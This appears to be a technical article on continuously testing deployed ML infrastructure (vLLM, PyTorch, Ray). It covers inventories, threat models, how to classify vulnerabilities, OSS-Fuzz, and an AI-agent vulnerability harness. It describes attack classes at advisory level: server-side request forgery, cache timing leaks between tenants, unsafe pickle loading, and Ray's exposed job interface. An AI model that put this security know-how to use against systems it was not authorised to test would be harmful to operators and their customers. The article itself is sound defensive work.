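# Continuous vulnerability discovery for deployed machine-learning infrastructure: pipelines, regression tracking and triage

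## Machine-learning infrastructure and the case for continuous testing

Machine-learning infrastructure is the software that loads, trains, serves and connects machine-learning models, together with the drivers beneath it. A model by itself is a large file of numbers, called weights. Making it usable takes a web server, a program that schedules the work, a library for arithmetic on large arrays, code for the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic, and a way to package everything for the machines it runs on. Like all software, these components have bugs. Some of the bugs are vulnerabilities, which let a person do something the operator never meant to allow, such as running their own code on the server, reading another customer's data or stopping the service for everyone. The model's learned behaviour is a separate subject. If a user talks a chatbot into giving bad advice,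 repairing the server will not help, because the fault lies in the model.

When a vulnerability becomes public, it usually receives a CVE, an identifier in a public catalogue that lets vendors, researchers and customers refer to the flaw by the same name. Many organisations look for vulnerabilities by commissioning occasional audits. In continuous vulnerability discovery, the organisation searches all the time, and each change to the software triggers part of the search.

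### One request, layer by layer

The running example is a company that operates a shared chat service. Many business customers, or tenants, use the same machines. Their users send text and images. Each tenant can upload an adapter, a small file of add-on weights that adjusts the shared model for that tenant. The service's inference engine, the server program that runs the model and answers requests, uses PyTorch and a set of GPUs.

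vLLM is an open-source inference engine that began at UC Berkeley. The feature list published with each release includes a web interface, support for models that read images, and support for many adapters at once. Many of vLLM's flaws are public, which makes it a convenient project to learn from. Its catalogue page on ecosyste.ms, *awesome-llama*, lists 84 security advisories (public notices that describe a flaw), including a few duplicates. The count partly reflects how hard people have looked for flaws, so it isn't a reliable way to rank vLLM against projects with fewer advisories.

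A user's request first reaches the network interface, where a web server checks the customer's key and unpacks the message, which may contain a picture or only the web address of one. If it contains an address, the server has to fetch the picture, which makes server-side request forgery possible. In this attack, an outsider gets the server to make a network request, typically to a machine inside the company that the outsider could not reach directly. vLLM has had several advisories of this kind for the component that fetches media, and another for one model's image and audio loading code, which bypassed that component's protections. The network interface also contains many denial-of-service flaws, which let one sender exhaust the server's memory or processor time. In one example from vLLM's advisories, a small audio file decompresses to an enormous one.

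The inference engine takes over next. It groups requests from different customers into batches to keep the GPUs busy, and it keeps a KV cache, a store of intermediate results, to avoid recomputing text it has already processed. If two requests open with the same long instructions, the second can reuse work from the first. This saves time but can also cause leakage between tenants, in which one customer learns about another's data through something they share. The attacker does not need to see any text, because an unusually quick answer can be enough to reveal that somebody else recently sent the same opening. vLLM lets operators mix an extra value, a "salt", into the cache's lookup to keep customers' entries apart, but one advisory describes a case in which the engine dropped the salt partway through a conversation that used tools. Several advisories also describe flaws that let a single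 malformed request terminate the engine for every customer.

The engine passes arrays of numbers, called tensors, to a tensor library, here PyTorch, which does the arithmetic. Much of a tensor library is written in C++, which does not stop a program from accessing memory outside what it has reserved. A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, or reads memory before writing anything to it. The consequences range from a crash to an attacker controlling the process. The engine therefore has to check the data it passes to the library. One vLLM advisory covers a case in which image data with the wrong shape crashed the server.

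The tensor library and the engine both call GPU kernels, small programs that run on the graphics processor. Memory errors occur in kernels too, and on a shared machine they can expose another user's data, because GPU memory that a program has not yet filled may still contain data from an earlier request. In CVE-2026-53923, a vLLM kernel for unpacking compressed weights truncated a large integer, which exposed uninitialised GPU memory on servers with several tenants. The advisory aggregator depscope.dev lists the severity as medium, but the chat service's owner might well rank it higher, since the service's main promise to customers is to keep them separate from one another.

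All of these programs run inside a container, a package that isolates software from the rest of the machine. A GPU container runtime sets up the container and deliberately makes an opening in that isolation so that the software inside can reach the GPU driver. The typical flaw is a container escape, in which code inside the container gains access to the host machine and whatever else runs on it. Container runtimes come from other vendors, so a team that watches only vLLM's advisories would miss these flaws.

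Before the service can answer anything, the engine has to load a model file, and this is where unsafe deserialisation occurs. Deserialisation turns stored bytes back into objects in a program. It is unsafe when the bytes come from an untrusted source and the format allows them to specify code to run, as Python's common "pickle" format does. vLLM has had this flaw both in how it loads weights and in how its processes exchange messages when a model spans several machines. The project fixed the weight-loading flaw, but a later advisory recorded that the fix could fail with versions of PyTorch, a library vLLM depends on, older than 2.6.0. Loading is a particular concern for the chat service because its customers supply some of the model files.

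### How long an audit stays accurate

In a security audit, specialists read and attack a system for a limited period, then deliver a list of flaws and recommendations. Their report describes one version on one date. Suppose the auditors of the chat service finished on 3 December 2025, the day on which vLLM (2026) dates its release 0.12.0. By 3 November 2026, the project had published at least 31 more releases, including 0.33.0, or about one every eleven days. Ten of them were small patches and 21 were larger versions. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) explains that the project has aimed for a release every two weeks since November 2025, partly because a fault is easier to trace through 500 changes than through a few thousand.

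In the year to late October 2026, ecosyste.ms counted 13,022 commits, the individual changes that make up a release, from 2,336 people. That is more than half of all commits since the project began in February 2023. By Luu's figures, June 2026 alone had 1,918 commits, or 64 a day. These numbers overstate how outdated the audit is. Many commits change documentation or code for hardware that the chat service does not use, and a commit count does not measure how much of the old code survives.

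The changes themselves are better evidence. vLLM has changed its version of PyTorch, the tensor library it runs on, at least twice since the release that the auditors examined. That release came with PyTorch 2.9.0, according to vLLM's notes. In April, vLLM 0.20.0 moved to PyTorch 2.11 and to a new major version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs. vLLM 0.27.0 moved to PyTorch 2.13.0. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* then added 584 commits, and the next release added 594.

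That next release, *v0.29.0*, would have done the most to make the audit out of date. It introduced a new version of the model runner, the component that executes the model, and made it the default for all models, except on some AMD hardware and with a few features. Most installations therefore no longer used the standard request path that auditors would have traced in December 2025. The release also fixed integer overflows in the kernels that apply adapters, which the chat service uses on every customised request. Another fix addressed a heap overflow (a write past the end of a reserved block of memory) in the code that moves data between GPUs. vLLM's release notes list these fixes outside the security section, and outsiders may never have been able to exploit them. The security section includes changes that clearly matter to the example service. The server now rejects oversized media before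 downloading all of it, and it no longer writes customers' or operators' secret keys into its startup logs.

An owner could keep the audit accurate by staying on 0.12.0, the version the auditors read, but the service would then miss every security fix published since.

### What a continuous process reacts to

Most software projects already have the tools for an alternative in continuous integration, the practice of running automated tests on each proposed change before it is merged into the main code. vLLM's system, as Luu describes it, has 266 test jobs in 37 groups. It selects and runs the jobs relevant to each change, returning results in one to two hours on average. Every night it runs the full set and compares the results with the previous night's.

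A security process uses the same machinery for other kinds of test. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for misbehaviour. Static analysis examines the source code without running it, for instance to check whether data from a request can reach a dangerous function. These tools report findings, which are suspected vulnerabilities. Somebody then has to triage the findings by confirming which are real, merging duplicates, ranking what remains and assigning each item to an owner. Some findings will be regressions, which are flaws that a change has introduced or brought back.

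New code is the obvious reason to rerun such tests, but new dependencies are nearly as important. vLLM 0.21.0 directly requires about seventy other packages, and for many of them it sets only a minimum version or no version limit. It sets no limit for Pillow, a widely used image library, so two installations of the same vLLM release, made a month apart, can decode customers' images with different code. Luu describes the same problem in testing. A test would pass on Monday and crash on Wednesday, and after hours of reading unrelated changes the team would discover that a new version of FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels, had come out in between. The project now fixes the version of every package in its tests, including indirect dependencies, and runs the full suite whenever it updates them. An operator can do the same for a live service and run security tests with each update.

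New knowledge of attacks is also a reason to retest code that hasn't changed. vLLM lets users require output that matches a text pattern, and certain patterns take so long to process that they tie up the server. One advisory covers two of the libraries that handle these patterns. Another covers a third library with the same missing time limit, and its title describes the flaw as a "missed sibling" of an earlier one. The first advisory was reason enough to check the third library, even without any change to its code.

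The remaining reason to re-examine old code is that tools improve. One denial-of-service flaw in vLLM's handling of settings for image models affected versions from 0.7.3, released in February 2025, until it was fixed in 0.31.0 in autumn 2026. It was therefore present in 0.12.0, the version the hypothetical auditors would have examined in December 2025. The public list does not record whether a new tool or a new reader found it. Either way, the flaw was more than a year and a half old, and a process that tested only new changes would have had no reason to revisit that code.

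### What an audit still does better

Automated tests catch the kinds of failure that somebody has thought to test for. In spring 2026, vLLM release 0.20.0 needed two emergency patches within two weeks, one for a fault that broke a model when operators split it across several GPUs of a certain type, and another for a fault that badly slowed a different model. Luu recounts that no test at the time ran those models end to end on that hardware. The project has since built nightly speed and accuracy tests, which a release must now pass along with the ordinary suite. Luu adds that the team cannot yet be sure its tests exercise all of the code. A security process built the same way will have similar gaps, probably in places where its builders did not think an attacker would go.

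A good auditor can ask whether the system should work this way at all. A test can check that the engine applies the KV cache salt correctly on a given route, but a person has to ask whether competing companies should share a cache, and how much speed the chat service would lose if each had its own. A static analyser can also flag each place where a process unpickles messages from other machines on the network, and the team can repair them one by one. An auditor who sees the third such place is likely to recommend a different message format, which would remove this whole class of flaw. The repeated trouble with fetching images looks similar, because requiring every model to use the same protected component would do more than patching another loader.

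Auditors can also consider facts that are not in the code, such as whether customers can upload adapters without review, or whether the GPU machines are on the same internal network as the billing system. These facts affect how much harm a flaw could do, and a fuzzer has no access to them.

A system's design changes far less often than its code, so this part of an audit goes out of date more slowly than a list of bugs. It makes sense to commission a new audit when the design changes, as it did when vLLM replaced its model runner, or when the chat service first let customers upload their own adapters. An audit on a fixed annual date would have coincided with either change only by chance.

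## Deciding what to test and what counts as a vulnerability

The team behind the chat service cannot test everything, so it starts by recording what the company runs. CVE-2025-47277 shows how detailed that record has to be. The flaw is in one of the ways vLLM passes the KV cache between machines, and an attacker who could reach the channel could run commands on the server. *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025), a bulletin from Red Hat, whose products include vLLM, lists four conditions that an installation must meet before the flaw matters. First, the installation uses an experimental transfer feature called PyNcclPipe, in a vLLM version from 0.6.5 to 0.8.4. Second, it runs V0, the older of vLLM's two engines, which stopped being the default in 0.8.0. Third, the machine is connected to a network besides the cluster's isolated internal one. Fourth, the operator relies on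 the `--kv-ip` setting to keep untrusted networks away from the channel.

A list of installed packages shows only which version each server has. With only that list, the team would have to treat every server in the affected version range as exposed, or ask how each one was started.

### Building the inventory

Version numbers have to be exact, because the same setting can do different things in different releases. In vLLM 0.20.0, the server's API key protected only URL paths beginning with `/v1`. By October 2026, according to vLLM's operator guide, *Security*, the key also covered `/v2`, `/inference` and `/cohere`. The suffix that a distributor adds to a version number matters too. Leidert (2025) announced in *Debian LTS Advisory DLA-4389-1* that Debian had fixed a PyTorch flaw in its package 1.7.1-7+deb11u1. PyTorch released 1.7.1 years before anyone reported the flaw, so a scanner that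 ignores everything after the hyphen will flag a server that has already been fixed.

Some of the information missing from a version number is in the build options. Some Python packages include their own copy of the encryption library OpenSSL. According to the vLLM project, the image library opencv-python-headless is one of them. Updating OpenSSL on the host does not update that copy.

The team should determine which features are enabled by recording the running server's command line and environment variables. In vLLM, the `--grpc-port` option opens a second interface that has no authentication or encryption, and setting `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1` adds an endpoint that lets callers run arbitrary methods on the engine. Plugins can also add endpoints or replace standard ones without warning, so the vLLM project suggests inspecting the server's list of routes after startup.

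GPU drivers and the container runtime are installed on the host, outside the container image, so they need a separate entry for each machine. The team records the image's digest, a hash of its contents, because a tag such as "latest" can point to a different image next week. For each model file and adapter, the team records a hash, the source, the format, and whether loading it requires `trust_remote_code`, an option that runs Python code shipped with the model. Cache directories also belong on the list, because vLLM loads their contents without checking integrity and some of the formats can run code.

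PyTorch's distributed features, which vLLM uses even on a single machine, can open a port on every network interface without this being set in vLLM's configuration. The team therefore measures network exposure by listing the ports that are actually open, then trying to reach them from each neighbouring network.

It also helps to record which components still have maintainers. PyTorch's *Security Policy* for TorchServe, an older model server, now includes a notice that the project plans no further security patches.

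Part of this inventory has a standard form, the software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of components with their versions, suppliers and dependencies. The two common formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX 1.5 added a component type for models, which can include a model card describing the training data, intended use and limitations. SPDX 3.0 added profiles for AI systems and datasets. These additions help trace where an adapter came from. CycloneDX can also describe a service's addresses and whether they require authentication, but a tool that scans a container image cannot fill in those fields because they depend on how the operator starts the server.

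Matching an SBOM against a list of CVEs produces false alarms too. In February 2026, Moroney filed a report against Fedora's PyTorch package for a flaw in qs, a JavaScript library (*CVE-2026-2391 python-torch*, 2026). Fedora closed it two months later as not a bug. Hanwate (2025) filed a PyTorch loading flaw against torchvision, a companion package that does not contain the faulty code, and that report took eight months to close.

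### Three attackers and what they control

A threat model records who might attack, what they control, and which security boundary they must not cross. Without one, engineers cannot triage a fuzzer's crash report, because the same crash may be harmless or serious depending on who can cause it. The chat service's threat model needs at least three entries.

**A public API client** has a key and controls the text, images and settings in a request. This attacker must not be able to run code on the server, reach the internal network, see another tenant's data or stop the service for others. In vLLM, the API key protects only some of the server's addresses. Without a key, a client can still run the model through `/invocations`, halt generation through `/pause` and change the model through `/update_weights`. vLLM recommends placing a reverse proxy in front of the engine to forward only requests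 to approved addresses. Ordinary request settings need limits as well. By default, a client can ask for up to 16,384 answers to one request, and the project suggests a limit of something like 64 or 128 for a public service.

Separating the tenants is harder. vLLM "does not provide isolation between tenants that share the same server process", and the guide describes cache salts as reducing particular risks without creating a boundary. The timing leak is easy to measure. In research that vLLM cites, a timing test on openings of eight tokens (short pieces of text) scored 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Images have a related problem because a client may label an image with an identifier so that the server can reuse earlier work. If two clients choose the same identifier for different images, the second client gets an answer about the first client's image.

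So the company promises its customers isolation between tenants, which the engine's developers do not promise the company. It could run a separate engine for each tenant, but would lose most of the savings from sharing GPUs. Suppose it instead puts a gateway in front of a shared engine. The gateway gives each tenant a secret random salt and replaces the image identifiers that clients supply. Any leak between tenants then counts as a vulnerability in the chat service, even if vLLM's maintainers would not accept it as one in vLLM.

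**A tenant who uploads an adapter** controls the bytes of a file that the server opens. The *Security Policy* shipped with version 2.6 of the main PyTorch library says that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted one is equivalent to running untrusted code. It recommends using a sandbox and preferring the safetensors format, which stores tensors and cannot specify code to run. For pickle files, the policy describes loading with `weights_only=True` as secure "to our knowledge". This mode permits only a short list of functions and types, and has been PyTorch's default since 2.6.

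PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* lists the limits of loading files with `weights_only=True`. This mode does not prevent denial of service, and memory corruption may still be possible. Even a file that loads correctly can produce an object that makes later code read or write out of bounds. PyTorch added these limits to its security policy in October 2025.

vLLM's advice on adapters is stricter. Loading them while the server runs "is not a secure operation", and only trusted administrators should have access to it. The chat service's business depends on accepting adapters from customers, so it can't simply follow that advice, but it can get closer to it. Tenants upload to a separate program, which accepts only safetensors, checks sizes and shapes inside a sandbox, and passes approved files to an internal account that does the loading. The boundary is then easy to write down: an adapter may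 change the answers its own tenant receives, and nothing else. Safetensors removes the code-execution risk of pickle, but the numbers and dimensions in the file still reach the GPU kernels. Those kernels are where fuzzing effort should go.

**A neighbour on the cluster network** is another workload in the same data centre, such as a monitoring tool that an intruder has taken over. It can send traffic to any reachable internal port. An attacker can sometimes gain this access through the model. For example, one of vLLM's optional demonstration tools runs code written by the model in a container that has network access by default.

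vLLM's guide assumes that the neighbour isn't there. All traffic between nodes, the machines that jointly run one model, is insecure by default, and the operator must put them on an isolated network. The assumption comes from PyTorch, whose distributed features have no authorisation, send messages unencrypted, and execute the work they receive without checks. Anyone who can reach them can run code with the privileges of the PyTorch process. The boundary is therefore the firewall around the nodes. Fuzzing the messages inside it would mostly find new ways to do what a neighbour could do anyway. A more useful test tries to connect from every other network after each deployment, and fails if any attempt succeeds.

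### When a documented danger is still a vulnerability

Under PyTorch's policy, nothing covered by its heading on secure use counts as a vulnerability, including untrusted models and the distributed features. This exclusion has affected how vulnerability databases treat reports about PyTorch. Corgea's *Withdrawn Advisory* reproduces a notice, rated 9.8 out of 10, about code execution through PyTorch's remote-call system. GitHub's advisory database withdrew the notice because it described "known functionality". A similar report, CVE-2024-48063, remains public, but OSV's *CVE-2024-48063* (2024), an entry in an open database of software flaws, notes that several parties dispute it as intended behaviour. Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* treats it as a non-issue under PyTorch's policy, but its status table still shows the packages as "vulnerable", so a scanner that reads only the table will raise an alarm.

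Under the same policy, a flaw does count as a vulnerability when it defeats a protection. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) describes CVE-2025-32434, in which a model file could run code despite `weights_only=True`. The harm is the same as with an ordinary pickle file, but Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, pointed out that PyTorch's documentation called this mode safe and that people used it for that reason. In January 2026, OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) recorded a way to corrupt memory in the same mode. That flaw received an advisory even though PyTorch had by then warned that memory corruption might be possible. Alexander Lent, commenting on Red Hat Bugzilla, called such flaws real security issues because "it's supposed to be a safe function".

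The rule also depends on which program loads the file. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, published a notice about unsafe loading in PyTorch Lightning, a training framework built on PyTorch. CERT/CC was concerned that users could load a malicious file without knowing it. PyTorch can reasonably warn developers who call its loading function directly, but that warning does little for someone whose framework makes the call for them.

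CVE-2025-47277 is harder to classify than any of these. It counts as a vulnerability because PyNcclPipe ignored the `--kv-ip` setting, but nearly everything else about it looks like a documented danger, since vLLM had told operators to isolate this traffic and the feature was experimental. Red Hat explains that the setting was meant to choose the network interface for the KV cache channel, but PyNcclPipe listened on all of them. vLLM acknowledged in its advisory that the channel should have been open only to the private network at that address. An operator could have read the instructions, set the private address, and still have had the channel open to an untrusted network. The lack of authentication made the consequences severe, but vLLM had already disclosed it.

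A working `--kv-ip` would not have helped Red Hat's products, which run vLLM in containers with a single network interface. Choosing an interface cannot isolate traffic there, so network access rules have to restrict who can connect.

Another vLLM advisory concerns a channel between machines and involves no broken setting. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* reports that the maintainers decided not to fix the vulnerability because the V0 engine was already off by default and the fix would have been invasive. They told users to secure the network instead. The advisory still has a severity score of 8.0, and a team that waits for a patch would wait indefinitely.

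### The dispute over Ray

Ray is Anyscale's framework for running Python programs across many machines, and vLLM can use it to run a model across several of them. Ray's job interface accepts code and executes it on the cluster, and in the disputed versions it did so without authenticating the caller. Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* credits researchers at the security company Bishop Fox with finding the issue in August 2023, and dates the first attacks to September. The issue received a severity score of 9.8.

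The official US record, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, includes Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray is "not intended for use outside of a strictly controlled network environment". Anyscale has a sound argument, since the interface is meant to run submitted code and Ray's security model already lets anyone who can connect to a cluster run code on all of it. A missing check on one interface therefore removes no protection that Ray had claimed to offer.

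The case against Anyscale rests on how people installed Ray. SentinelOne's *CVE-2023-48022* notes that Ray's dashboard exposes the interface by default. Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* describes attackers turning AI clusters into a self-spreading botnet, and puts the number of exposed Ray servers at more than 230,000. The figure covers reachable servers, many of which may never have been attacked. Still, an assumption about the network is hard to defend when so many installations do not meet it. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-48022* also describes the behaviour as a flaw.

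Ray 2.52.0 added optional token authentication, but neither side conceded, and OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) still marked the record as disputed in August 2026. Anyscale's reading of the design is fair, but it changes very little for the chat service. A neighbour that can reach the job interface still controls the cluster. It may also obtain credentials, because vLLM copies the main process's environment variables to the Ray workers unless the operator excludes them by name.

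The CVE record is a poor guide to exposure here because it lists only Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, while SentinelOne counts every version before 2.52.0 without token authentication as affected. A scanner that matches only the official version numbers, or hides disputed entries, could miss an open cluster that the inventory's record of reachable ports would show.

### Scope for the example service

The team can now sort findings by asking what failed. In a vulnerability, the software lets one of the three attackers cross a boundary that the service relies on. In a configuration error, the software behaves as documented, but the company has set it up so that an attacker can reach something meant for trusted users. An ordinary bug doesn't let any of the attackers do anything new. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists CVE-2025-3730, a crash in a PyTorch function used for training, but notes doubts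 about whether it is a vulnerability. The chat service never trains models, so for this team the crash is an ordinary bug.

The category determines who makes the repair but not how urgent it is. An open Ray interface, for example, should be repaired before most of the vulnerabilities in the table.

| Finding | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A request returns data left in GPU memory by another tenant | Vulnerability | A client crosses the boundary between tenants |
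| One malformed request stops the engine for everyone | Vulnerability | A client can deny service to others |
| The engine drops a salt that the gateway supplied | Vulnerability | A protection the service relies on has failed |
| The gateway sends one tenant's requests without a salt | Configuration error | vLLM shares the cache by default |
| `/pause` is open to the internet | Configuration error | The proxy should block it |
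| A safetensors adapter makes a GPU kernel write out of bounds | Vulnerability | A tenant controls the file and can affect others |
| A pickle adapter runs code because a script turned `weights_only` off | Configuration error | PyTorch warns against this for untrusted files |
| A pickle adapter runs code with `weights_only` on | Vulnerability | PyTorch's restricted loading mode has failed |
| An adapter worsens only its own tenant's answers | Ordinary bug | No boundary is involved |
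| A neighbour can reach Ray's job interface or PyTorch's internal ports | Configuration error | Both projects require a controlled network |
| A channel listens on all networks despite a private address in its settings | Vulnerability | The software ignored the operator's restriction, as in CVE-2025-47277 |
| A malformed message from one node crashes another, inside a working firewall | Ordinary bug | Only trusted machines can send it; the category changes if a client's data can shape the message |

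## Building the pipeline and containing it

With the scope written down, the chat service's team needs software that runs the search and saves what it finds. Google's OSS-Fuzz, which has fuzzed open-source projects since 2016, is a well-documented design to copy. Cloudflare, a web infrastructure and security company, described a newer design in June 2026, in which AI agents search the company's own source code. The team could run both, since a fuzzer and an agent reading code will probably find different flaws.

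### OSS-Fuzz, from daily build to public report

Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2026), in *Does Programming Language Matter?*, counted 1,311 projects on OSS-Fuzz in September 2025. The tensor library TensorFlow uses the service. A maintainer or volunteer first writes the fuzz targets, the small programs that pass generated inputs to the code under test, and commits instructions for building them. vLLM is largely Python with C++ and GPU code underneath. Trail of Bits' *Continuously fuzzing Python C extensions* (2024) explains how to test such a mixture on OSS-Fuzz with Atheris, a fuzzer for Python and the C code it calls.

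Google's *Architecture* page for OSS-Fuzz describes what happens next. A builder compiles the project and uploads the fuzz targets to cloud storage, once a day by default and at most four times a day. ClusterFuzz, the software that distributes the work, downloads the targets and runs them on many machines. When an input causes a crash, ClusterFuzz files a report in a restricted issue tracker and copies in the project's owners. The report includes the type of crash, its severity and the range of commits that introduced the bug. After the developers fix the code in their own repository, ClusterFuzz retests it and closes the issue if the crash has gone. The report becomes public after a successful retest or 90 days after filing, whichever comes first.

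ClusterFuzz splits all of this into a queue of small tasks, which Google's *Architecture* page for ClusterFuzz lists. Separate tasks run a fuzzing session, shrink a crashing input to its smallest form, find which revisions introduced the crash, and check whether an old reproducer still works. Another prunes the corpus, the collection of saved inputs that together reach as much of the code as possible. Fuzzing tolerates interruption, so it runs on cheap machines that the cloud provider may reclaim at any moment. Tasks that must finish, such as retesting old reproducers, run on stable machines. In *ClusterFuzz*, Arya (2019) shows the cheap machines writing new crashes to a database, where the stable ones pick them up.

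Arya also advises using builds from a project's existing continuous integration system, and fuzzing the release version because the extra internal checks in a debugging version trigger many unimportant alarms. The chat service can only partly follow the first recommendation because its ordinary container images lack sanitizers, which are checks the compiler adds to a program to detect memory errors as it runs. The team must therefore build each component a second time, with sanitizers, from the same commit.

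Google (2019) reported that ClusterFuzz often detects a bug within hours after it is introduced and verifies the fix within a day. A project that builds once a day may wait longer, because it cannot start fuzzing a morning's change until the next build.

When such a system reports few or no bugs, it is hard to tell why. Shirai and colleagues analyzed only the 563 of the 1,311 projects that had at least ten bugs. Some of the others had joined only recently. But they argue that a project that has run for a long time and found almost nothing probably has a faulty configuration or fuzz targets that reach very little code. They also cite earlier research in which about 9.4% of OSS-Fuzz projects had build failures. The team should treat a failed build as an incident, because a fuzzer that keeps testing last month's build can appear to be working normally.

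OSS-Fuzz accepts only open-source projects, so it could test vLLM but not the chat service's own gateway or its program for checking uploaded adapters. For private code, Google's *FAQ* points to ClusterFuzz, an open-source tool that a company can install on its own machines. ClusterFuzzLite, a smaller version, runs inside an existing continuous integration system and is easier to start with.

### Cloudflare's agents

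Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a system that began as a file of about 450 lines of instructions, which an AI agent followed on one repository. It found real bugs, but a single run found only about half as many as several runs combined, and mostly the simpler ones. After an hour or so, the agent filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and lost track of bugs it had found earlier. If the session crashed, the work started over. Cloudflare turned each phase of the instructions into a separate agent, and added a database and an orchestrator, the program that assigns and records the agents' work. About six weeks after the first run, the system covered 128 repositories.

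The resulting Vulnerability Discovery Harness has eight stages. In the recon stage, three agents read a repository in parallel and describe its architecture and how someone might attack it. They start from about ten built-in attack classes, such as injection, memory corruption and timing leaks, and can invent others to suit the code. Cloudflare then treats the repository as a grid, with areas of the code on one axis and attack classes on the other. For the chat service's adapter checker, one cell might pair the code that reads tensor shapes with memory corruption.

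Each agent in the hunt stage takes a narrow task. It reads the code, compiles fragments of it and attacks them in a sandbox, an enclosed environment where a crash does no harm. Cloudflare credits the sandbox with its largest gain in quality. An agent that notices something promising outside its task starts a "sibling" agent with a precise description of where to look, then continues its own task. Siblings account for roughly 9% of tasks, but the share ranges from almost none to a fifth depending on the model. An agent that lacks a tool can request it on a central wishlist, and the system reruns the task once a person has supplied the tool.

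In the validate stage, ordinary code checks the form of each finding and a separate agent tries to disprove it. Five more stages then run in a continuous loop while hunting goes on. Gapfill creates new hunting tasks for thinly tested cells of the grid. Dedup merges findings that have the same cause, and trace looks for other repositories that use the flawed code and queues hunts there. Feedback uses rejected findings and shallow runs to rewrite the instructions for queued tasks. The report stage is a script that uses no model. Because these stages loop, a flaw found in the last hour of a run still leads to a search of the repositories that depend on the affected code.

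The chat service should depart from Cloudflare's design at the recon stage, where Cloudflare has its agents write the threat model. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, is more cautious. In *Demystifying AI Exploits*, Czarniak (2026) argues that source code rarely contains the full business intent and that internal documents are often out of date. An agent could read all of vLLM without learning that this company promises to isolate its customers from one another. The team already has a description of three attackers and their boundaries, and can give it to the recon agents as a starting point.

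### Reasons for the design

Cloudflare advises building persistence before parallelism. Every stage writes to the same single-file SQLite database, keyed by run, repository and stage. If run 12 fails while agents are validating findings in the gateway repository, the database shows that the hunt stage is complete, so the orchestrator resumes at validation on restart. The orchestrator also saves each finding as soon as an agent reports it, so a crash loses only the tasks in progress. Cloudflare uses 50 to 200 workers at a time, and without saved state, adding workers would only increase the work that one failure can destroy. The chat service's team should store the commit, container digest and AI model version with each result, or nobody will be able to repeat the run later.

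Each agent keeps its context below a quarter of the window. Czarniak gives an example of how long inputs can cause errors. If untrusted data enters a variable on line 10 and the program cleans it on line 500, a model reading everything at once may overlook the cleaning step and report a flaw that isn't there. Czarniak also notes that splitting a large codebase into pieces can make the model lose track of data that flows between them. Recon's architecture notes and the trace stage should recover some of those connections, though Cloudflare doesn't report how many.

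Cloudflare uses different models to find bugs and to check the findings. When it ran several models on the same code, each found a different share of the bugs, and a second model is less likely to accept the first one's mistakes. Cloudflare's post calls the second model "unbiased", which is too strong because two models can easily learn the same misconception from similar training data. Cloudflare also does not compare this setup with having a fresh copy of the same model check the findings.

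The ability to swap models is also useful because providers withdraw and replace them. By September 2026, Mboizi (2026) was reporting in *Cloudflare and CrowdStrike Bring AI Agents Into the Cyber Defense Fight* that Cloudflare used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber to find and repair vulnerabilities. Czarniak recommends pinning each model to a frozen version so that a silent update cannot change the results. A team can do this and still swap models if it keeps the version constant within a run and changes it deliberately between runs. Cloudflare already tests whether each prompt change improves coverage on a repository set aside for the purpose, and the same test would work for a new model.

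Tracing across repositories is worthwhile where one project relies on another to check its inputs, which is common in machine-learning infrastructure. For example, a PyTorch function that doesn't check the shape of its input is harmless until vLLM passes it a customer's malformed image. An agent has to read both projects to find out whether this can happen and what the result would be. The trace stage therefore needs an index of functions across all the repositories and an accurate graph of which project depends on which. It uses them to determine whether an outsider's input can reach the vulnerable function.

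### Where to start, and what surprised Cloudflare

Cloudflare recommends starting with three of the eight stages, recon, hunt and validate, with their state in a database and a validator that cannot file findings of its own. It suggests leaving out tracing until a team has more than one repository that matters, and a dedicated deduplication agent until duplicates become a serious nuisance. The chat service would need tracing almost immediately, because its gateway, its adapter checker and vLLM all handle the same requests.

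Cloudflare connected Semgrep, a static analyser, to every part of its system, but the hunting agents never called it in a month of runs. They read and ran the code instead. Cloudflare concluded that teams should not add static analysis early. That is reasonable advice about giving the tool to agents, but those runs do not show what Semgrep would have found. The chat service can run a static analyser as an ordinary job and put its findings in the same queue. Czarniak likewise recommends keeping such tools for routine checks.

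The wishlist became the most used tool in the system, with 25,472 entries. In one, an agent asked for a FreeBSD virtual machine to confirm a finding from start to finish. Agents working on vLLM would presumably ask for particular GPUs.

Errors from the model provider were less visible. The provider sometimes returned a temporary failure as text inside a response marked as successful, so the orchestrator recorded the task as finished with no findings. Cloudflare now checks the text of the response as well as its status. It also marks any hunt with no findings as "shallow" and puts it back in the queue, since a suspiciously quick and empty hunt usually means that something the agent depended on had crashed. Some code will have nothing to find, so this rule needs a limit on repeats, and Cloudflare caps the number of tasks for each repository.

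Maintainers of open-source software may not need to build any of this. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes one project's experience with Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a hosted service that opened in October 2026. The developer pancake applied on behalf of radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs. Two weeks later, 372 reports with reproducers arrived for a project that one person maintains as a hobby. vLLM's maintainers could use a service like this. The chat service would benefit from the fixes, but it would still have to test its private code and its own configuration.

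### What starts a run

Fuzzing has the least time when it runs on a proposed code change, because a developer is waiting for the result. Google's *Running ClusterFuzzLite* gives a default of ten minutes, and the run stops at the first crash. Shirai and colleagues cite experiments in which sessions of only 15 minutes found critical bugs. CIFuzz, the equivalent tool for projects on OSS-Fuzz, saves time by running only the fuzz targets that the change affects, provided the project collects coverage data. According to Google's *Continuous Integration*, CIFuzz reports a crash only if it can reproduce it and older builds do not crash on the same input, so developers don't have to deal with existing bugs before they can merge their work. ClusterFuzzLite can also compare against older builds, but only if the team saves them.

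Nightly runs find bugs that the short runs miss. In ClusterFuzzLite's batch mode, every fuzz target runs for longer, and a crash in one does not stop the others. Batch mode reports old crashes as well as new ones, and it builds up the corpus that the next day's short runs start from. Google treats daily pruning of that corpus as mandatory because redundant inputs otherwise accumulate and slow down fuzzing.

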